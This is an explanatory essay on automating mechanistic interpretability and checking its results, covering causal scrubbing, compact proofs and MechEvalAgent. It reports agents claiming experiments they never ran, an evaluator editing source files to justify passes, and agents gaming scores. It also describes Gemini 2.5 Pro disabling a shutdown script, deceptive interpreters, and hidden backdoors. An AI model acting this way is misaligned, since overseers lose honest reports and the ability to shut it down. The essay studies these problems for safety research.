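The researchers exchange the query and key weights (QK) of attention heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, run the model on 40 prompts, and compare the next-token probabilities with the original ones. They then do the same with the value and output weights (OV), which determine what each head writes. The distance between the two heads is

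$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that ACDC uses.

The distances make it possible to score a grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

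$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all heads. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, then $s = 0.33$. If the two are the other way round, the head seems to be in the wrong group and $s = -0.33$.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-pass, average | One-pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
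| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The Greater-Than circuit is missing, presumably because all eight of its attention heads belong to one human group. On the other circuits, the experts' groups scored at least as well as the average run of either system, and every average was above the random baseline. The agent again did not clearly outperform the one-pass system. For four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to match the experts' groups more closely, which suggests the measure detects something real.

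One use of the measure is to pick the most coherent grouping from many runs of an interpreter, since results varied a lot between runs. But it doesn't test the descriptions. An agent could group the three name movers together, describe them as counting commas, and get the same score as with a correct description. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look alike, because exchanging them changes little. Heads that do the same job in different layers may fail the test because they read and write in different directions. Haklay and colleagues present the measure only as a proof of concept.

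### Causal scrubbing

To test the content of an explanation, people have to state it more precisely. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) is an automatic test for explanations drawn as diagrams. Each diagram shows what each important part of the network computes and which other parts it depends on, and anything left out is assumed not to matter.

Take a network that reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Someone claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines their answers, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the claim implies that certain replacements are harmless:

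- A's activity can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. It can't come from (2, 6, 7).
- B's activity can come from (1, 9, 2), because 9 is greater than 3.
- C's activity can come from any input at all.

If the claim is right, D should still answer yes. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, choosing at random among the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It works backwards from the output and applies the same rule to the inputs of each part. It then measures how much of the network's performance survives:

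$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where each $L$ is an average loss, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the right answers are in random order.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis about which three heads matter and how two of them work recovered 88% of performance. Adding an explanation of how the third head works reduced this to 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

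The test also showed that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete. On text where induction is likely to help, that account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. The researchers then let the head match three consecutive tokens, added some paths for information, and treated three earlier heads as a special case. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

This suits automation well because the program derives the experiment from the hypothesis, and HyVE's agents failed mostly at inventing good experiments. However, an agent would have to state its explanation as a diagram with exact rules, and most agents so far write ordinary prose.

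### Hypotheses that pass when they shouldn't

A false hypothesis can score 100% under causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the right answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The model just returns the first bit, but the hypothesis claims that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random, which makes the model's answer random. This doesn't lower its accuracy, because the first bit matches the right answer only half the time anyway.

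| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after, so the false hypothesis passes. Comparing the errors on each input would reveal the problem. Another remedy is to search for the permitted replacements that increase the error most, instead of choosing them at random.

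The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, or two procedures that always give the same result. For example, a hypothesis that some part of a network "sorts a list" will pass no matter which sorting procedure the network uses. Redwood Research says an incomplete hypothesis can also look complete if it leaves out parts of the network that hurt performance, like IOI's negative name movers.

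Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, said this was because the method is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. He thinks they look bad because they are bad. The results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and would rather judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

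### Compact proofs

The strictest standard is a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of how a network works to prove that its accuracy is at least some number $b$. The proof must hold for every possible input, so it has to use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

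The test case is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The 151 models trained on this task have an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head attends much more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1) and copies what it attends to.

Without an explanation, the only proof is to run the network on all $64^4$ inputs, almost 17 million. Knowing how the network is built reduces the work. The head's output is a weighted average over positions, so its behaviour on a mixed sequence lies between its behaviour on simpler ones. Checking sequences such as (10, 50, 10, 30) and (20, 50, 20, 30), which contain at most three different numbers, is enough to show that the network gets (10, 50, 20, 30) right. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The "sub-cubic"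 proofs reduce the work further by using the full explanation.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with looser bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

A good explanation gives a high guarantee from a short proof, so researchers can grade an explanation by its guarantee and the length of its proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these as measures of accuracy and simplicity. They can also be used to settle disputes between explanations. For example, researchers had published conflicting explanations of networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of clock arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted these explanations and a new one into proofs, and the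 new one gave better guarantees with shorter proofs.

Checking every input would take far too much computation for a language model, since GPT-2 could receive about $10^{70}$ different sequences of just 15 tokens. Short proofs have a different problem, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Suppose an explanation leaves out a small term in each of two components, and each term could be anywhere between −1 and 1. In practice the terms may cancel, but a proof that doesn't account for why they cancel has to allow for a total as low as −2. Over many components, the worst case can grow until the guarantee is useless. Using a cruder bound on what the explanation left out reduced the guarantee for one version of the sub-cubic proof to 0.0003%.

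*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the main bottleneck for larger models was that people still wrote each proof by hand. AI may well remove that bottleneck, but the noise would remain because it is part of the network.

Formal methods can also test the tools that interpreters rely on. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied SAEs and transcoders for five small language models. Replacing one word with a synonym could change the most active features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. In the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, only eight or nine of the 20 most active features stayed the same after such a replacement (an overlap score of 0.27). Some of this difference is legitimate, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token after 21% of these replacements.

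Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to calculate the largest possible gap between the SAE's reconstruction and the model's activity, over a region containing all the synonyms. Training the SAE to lower this bound reduced it by about 90% at one layer. But the verifier handles one layer at a time and does not yet scale to a whole model.

### Rerunning the code

Many false reports contain errors that are much easier to find, such as a conclusion that contradicts the agent's own results. MechEvalAgent, which Bai and colleagues built on Claude Code, looks for these errors by running the code behind a finding. It checks whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree, whether someone else can reproduce the results, and whether the finding extends to new data or another model. To test reproducibility, a fresh session repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, so it can't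 copy the conclusions.

They tested it on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half replications of published work and half investigations of open questions, and people had written the other ten. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one of coherence. These are some of the problems in the agents' projects:

| Subject | What the agent reported | What was wrong |
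|---|---|---|
| IOI | The evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis | The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance |
| Acronyms | A correlation of 0.66 for the circuit | The agent used only the first 20 examples; the full set gave 0.72 |
| Unanswerable questions | The circuit is important | Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts |
| Instructions in several languages | A neuron's support for the whole task is +0.13 | The figure came from translation alone |

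The IOI case looks like another effect of memory. The agent's circuit did not work, but the agent still wrote the conclusion someone would write after reading the 2022 paper.

Some agents reported experiments that they had not run. In his talk about the project, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have removed components when their code did not, or that presented correlational checks as causal ones. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit but had only checked whether each component was on the list it had been given. Someone who read only the report could not have noticed this. Human projects had gaps too. One repository contained no code for two of the experiments in its paper, although this doesn't show that the researchers never ran them.

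MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. Versions that could not run code agreed on only about 45% and tended to fail projects too often. The full system found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 that they had missed, and usually took under half an hour to evaluate an agent's project. Some of the extra problems may be false alarms, because the system ran three times and counted a failure if any run reported one. The experts, who rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, were also three of the paper's authors, and only one was assigned to each project.

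People found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed, including the misleading figure of +0.13 in the table. The evaluator also had some of the faults it was looking for. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it sometimes played down negative evidence. The researchers restricted its access to files and tracked every change. Tan says the bottleneck is now reviewing agents' work rather than getting them to run experiments, and that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator.

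### The interpreter's honesty

An interpreter could also misreport its findings on purpose. The proposed safeguards are mostly the same as those against honest mistakes, but they need to depend less on the interpreter's cooperation.

One check is to have independent interpreters study the same question. A second copy of the same model is only partly independent, because it has memorised the same material and has the same tendencies. Bai and colleagues suggest using several different models as evaluators, but different models can also share memorised material. Claude and GPT-5 had both memorised parts of the IOI circuit, so their agreement about it would prove little.

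Causal tests are harder to pass with a wrong explanation. CHIVE (Karvonen and colleagues) treats the investigating agent's explanation as unproven and relies only on the measured effects of its experiments. It also concludes that causal claims based on tools that read a model's activations are only suggestive until someone tests them by intervening. Ideally, the interpreter commits to a prediction, and a separate program then runs the experiment on inputs the interpreter did not choose.

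Finally, people can check a sample of the reports, as Barez and colleagues recommend. If 2% of reports are false, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one false report, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. At 2.2 hours each, 150 checks would take 330 hours. Checkers can also miss problems. The experts in Bai and colleagues' study overlooked many, even when they were examining the right project. Random checks can therefore show whether false reports are common, but people also need to examine every report that an important decision depends on.

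## Why might automation matter most for fully reverse-engineering a frontier model?

The more of a model people want to explain, the more work they need to automate. Most useful results so far answer one question about one model, such as why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian. Full reverse-engineering aims to explain everything a model computes, including behaviour that nobody has thought to ask about.

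A question's wording doesn't always show how much of a model researchers must understand to answer it. "Why did the model reply in Russian?" concerns a few conversations, and a researcher can stop after finding the cause. But a confident "no" to "Is there any situation in which this model would sabotage our code?" requires knowing that nothing in the network would do so on any input. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues more generally that answering even a specific question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This is probably the best safety reason for wanting a complete account of a model, but producing one would take far more labour than people could supply.

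### Thirty million features

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku also contained 30 million features.

Suppose a person needs five minutes to describe each feature, a little more than the 3.6 minutes Transluce's expert took per neuron. Describing thirty million features would take 2.5 million hours, or 1,250 working years of 2,000 hours each. The table compares this with the cost of using Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent ($0.39 to $1.70 per feature) or Delphi with detection scoring (about 0.6 cents per feature).

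| Features | Person | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1,250 working years | $12 million to $51 million | $180,000 |
| 1 billion | 42,000 working years | $390 million to $1.7 billion | $6 million |

These figures are only illustrative. The prices come from small open models, and a frontier model's features may be harder to describe. Thirty million is the size of a dictionary that researchers chose to train, not a count of what the model contains. The second row is included because Amodei thinks that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts.

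A list of descriptions also leaves out how the features interact. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. Only around a hundred features are active at each token, so most pairs don't matter on a given prompt, but a complete account has to cover all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the connections between features directly from the weights, without using any prompt. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but the connections were often harder to interpret than an attribution graph because many are interference with no useful role.

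Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits in small models designed to be easy to interpret. At that rate, a million circuits would take one researcher 4,000 working years, and a frontier model's circuits would surely be harder to reverse-engineer.

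Checking the results is also a problem. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random fraction of automated explanations, for example 5%. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million reviews. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 62 years of full-time work. A much smaller sample could estimate the overall error rate, but if one description in 100,000 concealed something dangerous, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one.

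### Automating one step at a time

When, by his count, researchers understood only about three circuits in real language models well, Neel Nanda guessed that the most realistic path to understanding superhuman systems is to gradually automate more and more of the work using weaker systems. People would have to make sure they understand those weaker systems and that the systems are aligned with what people want.

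Nanda also warned against starting automation too early. Researchers who skip the stage of understanding circuits in detail can easily fool themselves with techniques that look scalable but don't work. They need known circuits to test new techniques on, and he thought the field perhaps shouldn't focus hard on automation until it had at least 20 varied examples. It probably doesn't have 20 reliable ones even now. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published circuits, and some of the published labels were wrong.

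The proposal depends on whether trust passes from one model to the next. Suppose people have good reason to trust model A, A examines the more capable model B, and B then examines C. A's honesty doesn't make its report on B correct. If each examination has a 95% chance of being sound, and the chances are independent, then five in a row are all sound with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

and ten in a row with probability 0.60.

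The errors probably wouldn't be independent, which could make things worse. If A relies on attribution graphs, which don't explain why a head attends to one token and not another, A could approve B despite a flaw in B's attention. If B then used attribution graphs to check C, it could miss the same kind of flaw. Barez and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop, where using automated interpretability to improve the models that do the interpreting can entrench existing errors and raise scores without improving understanding.

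Independent checks at each step would help. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. If interpreter A predicts that patching one attention head of model B will change B's answer from "Mary" to "John", a separate program can run the experiment. Claims of this kind can therefore be checked without trusting A or fully understanding it.

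The kind of system A is matters much more when A claims that nothing else in B is relevant, because no single experiment can confirm that. Even then, requiring a full understanding of A would make the plan unworkable, since nobody fully understands any model capable of doing this work. A more practical standard is that A reliably finds planted flaws in models like B and shows no sign of misreporting what it finds. That would be weaker evidence than Nanda's proposal seems to require.

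The steps between models also have to be small enough. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the alignment problem, very roughly, as keeping a developer's most powerful system within the range of capability that the developer knows how to make safe. An interpreter has to be within that range and still be capable enough to extend it to the next model. If developers train new models faster than interpreters can explain the current ones, the plan fails even if every report is correct.

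### Is full understanding still a realistic goal?

Nanda himself has become much less hopeful. Introducing an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's, and listed several obstacles:

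- Models can spread features across several layers in superposition.
- Current models write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold extended conversations, which makes the algorithms to explain much more complex.
- SAEs leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Backup components obscure the results of causal experiments.

Nanda's team now prefers to measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that track a real safety goal. Its main example is the steering that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's alignment tests had found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of research on them. In his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,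 Nanda said the field's work on near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem.

In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

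These are good examples of answering a specific question without a full explanation, but they don't show how to rule out a problem that nobody suspects. Gao's case for full understanding is strongest for such problems. Gao argues that people who don't know why an alignment method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that many current methods will certainly fail at some point. A deeper understanding is also more likely to carry over to future systems that look very different from today's.

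Gao also argues that progress on ambitious work can be measured. For example, researchers could replace a feature's real activity with activity simulated from its description, and see whether the target model still performs as well. They could also require circuits to pass causal scrubbing without any loss of performance. On the strictest tests Gao can think of, every existing method scores exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress, though it is also a sign of how far away the goal is.

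Amodei wants a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, without necessarily explaining every computation. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. Anthropic's results from 2026 are mixed. An audit identified all three models that researchers had trained to be overt saboteurs, but an agent with an NLA and no access to the training data found a concealed motive in at most 15% of its attempts.

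In 2026, *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argued that if interpretability research has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, work will survive because it beats those methods rather than because it produces understanding. That November, Barez and colleagues rated ambitious interpretability as highly robust to deception by the target model but hard to scale, and automated interpretability as easier to scale but not very robust to deception. Automating the ambitious approach might therefore sacrifice its main advantage, robustness to deception.

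More labour would help with only some of the obstacles. DeepMind's team suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics on which researchers have made little progress. Automation could help with this tail because agents could study thousands of minor mechanisms that would never be worth a researcher's time. But describing more SAE features will not remove SAEs' reconstruction error, and running more patching experiments will not stop backup components from distorting the results. Agents would have to invent better methods, which is much harder than applying existing ones.

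### Training models that are easier to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have simpler circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

The researchers then pruned the models to find the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted text equally well.

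One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The complete circuit has only 12 nodes and nine edges.

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If two of ten tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2, but if the list grows to 40 tokens, it falls to 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation predicted a failure that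 nobody had been looking for, which is strong evidence that it is right.

However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that it will not be feasible to train frontier models this way or to use the method to interpret existing ones in full. DeepMind's team likewise saw no sign in 2025 that inherently readable models would become efficient enough.

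Weight-sparse models could still help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of them up to GPT-3's level and looking for patterns that also occur in frontier models. They also trained "bridges", which translate activity between a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Training a bridged model that covers only a narrow subject, such as deception, might be affordable even when the dense model is a frontier model.

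Researchers have since found other encouraging results in small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. Its neurons are easy to describe automatically, and moderately wider layers can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity. This may be a more efficient route, but the evidence comes from a small testbed.

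Readable models would still need automation. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and some minor parts left out of the researchers' description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and say that people may need automated interpretability to make sense of them. They also suspect that automation is held back by a lack of good basic units, which sparse models could supply.

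### Wrong units and missing parts

Automation could produce a thorough catalogue of the wrong units. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) points out that not all SAE features correspond to something people can interpret and use, and that researchers may need to rethink the basic units. If they did, many of the 30 million descriptions would become useless.

This is a serious objection to relying on any one catalogue, but it is also a reason to automate the work. If a better kind of dictionary replaced SAEs, agents could describe all the new features for another $12 million to $51 million, while people would need another 1,250 years of work. Cheap descriptions make it easier to compare several kinds of unit, as long as researchers have a test for which is best.

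The parts that no method explains may be the most important ones. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, larger SAEs capture new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the unexplained remainder contains real concepts as well as noise. Suppose a model has a backdoor that one prompt in a million triggers. An account that is right about every other prompt would be 99.9999% accurate and still miss the backdoor, so even a very high average score can't rule one out.

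DeepMind's team is willing to accept an incomplete account and to ignore the messy heuristics or bound their effects. A program can help locate what is missing. In an attribution graph, the parts of the computation that the graph fails to explain appear as error nodes with no incoming edges, so the program could flag every answer that depends heavily on them and pass it to an agent or a person. It could check far more prompts than people could. But it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in those prompts, unless something in the weights revealed it.

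### Who has to understand the explanation?

If agents explained an entire frontier model, no person could hold the whole explanation in mind. The commenter on Gao's essay argues that AI systems pick up much of the detail of the world they learn from, which is more than a human can know. At best, people could look up the parts they needed for a given question.

*Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops models that AI agents can interpret easily, and uses language models to test how readable they are. It acknowledges that these tests may not measure how readable the models are to people. Similarly, an AI interpreter might be able to predict a frontier model's behaviour from an explanation that people find as obscure as the original weights.

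Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, treat human understanding as a goal in itself, not only a way to find faults. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which a model works out what the user knows and helps the user understand the model better. An interpretability agent, by contrast, investigates a target model and may not teach people anything. They cite research that taught chess grandmasters new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, and suggest that a language model could teach such concepts through questions and exercises suited to each player.

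Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation is an inefficient way to produce a complete explanation, and that experiments are hard to repeat because the user's replies are part of the method. The approach also relies on the model's cooperation, so they recommend other methods for high-stakes decisions about a model that may be deceptive. They do suggest questioning such a model while researchers alter its internal activity. To mislead them, the model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the interventions revealed.

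People can benefit from an explanation without following every detail. If an interpreter reports that a particular circuit makes the target model write insecure code, an engineer can switch off the circuit and see whether the insecure code disappears. But the engineer can't use this test to check whether the interpreter has found every such circuit. For the sabotage question, people would therefore depend on an AI system's claim that it left nothing out, however well it explained the parts it showed them.

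### Fast progress on work that is easy to check

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR also publishes time horizons for leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

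*Prospects for alignment automation* estimates that AI would need a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours to do open-ended interpretability research, including developing new paradigms. Drawing on METR's work, it assumes that time horizons double every 100 to 250 days, and forecasts that AI will reach this range between 2027 and 2030. At that pace, going from 40 hours to 1,000 would take from about 15 months to just over three years.

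The forecast depends on longer time horizons bringing better judgement, and they may not. In the two studies from August 2026, agents did well on alignment problems that could be scored reliably, but even the best model was barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals. A model with a 1,000-hour horizon on software tasks could still be a poor judge of whether an explanation of a neural network is good.

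Interpretability could fall further behind the models it studies if AI speeds up capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research gets clearer feedback. Its author spent only about a week on the question and describes the forecast as very uncertain. The reasoning is plausible, though, because it is much easier to measure whether a new training method lowers the loss than whether an explanation of a model is complete.

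Interpretability is better suited to automation than most safety research. Tan calls it "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and causal tests can check the findings. Agents could soon become very good at predicting the effects of interventions or finding smaller circuits that pass a fixed test. But nobody has a comparable test for whether an explanation uses the right units or leaves out something important.

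Designing such tests may be the best use of researchers' time while agents still need help with open-ended work. Researchers could start with Gao's strictest measures, because existing methods score zero on them and any real improvement would be easy to see. However, agents that can try thousands of explanations will find any false ones that a test accepts, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent has already tended to game its score. Researchers would need to try to fool each test themselves, using explanations they know to be false, before they let agents optimise for it.
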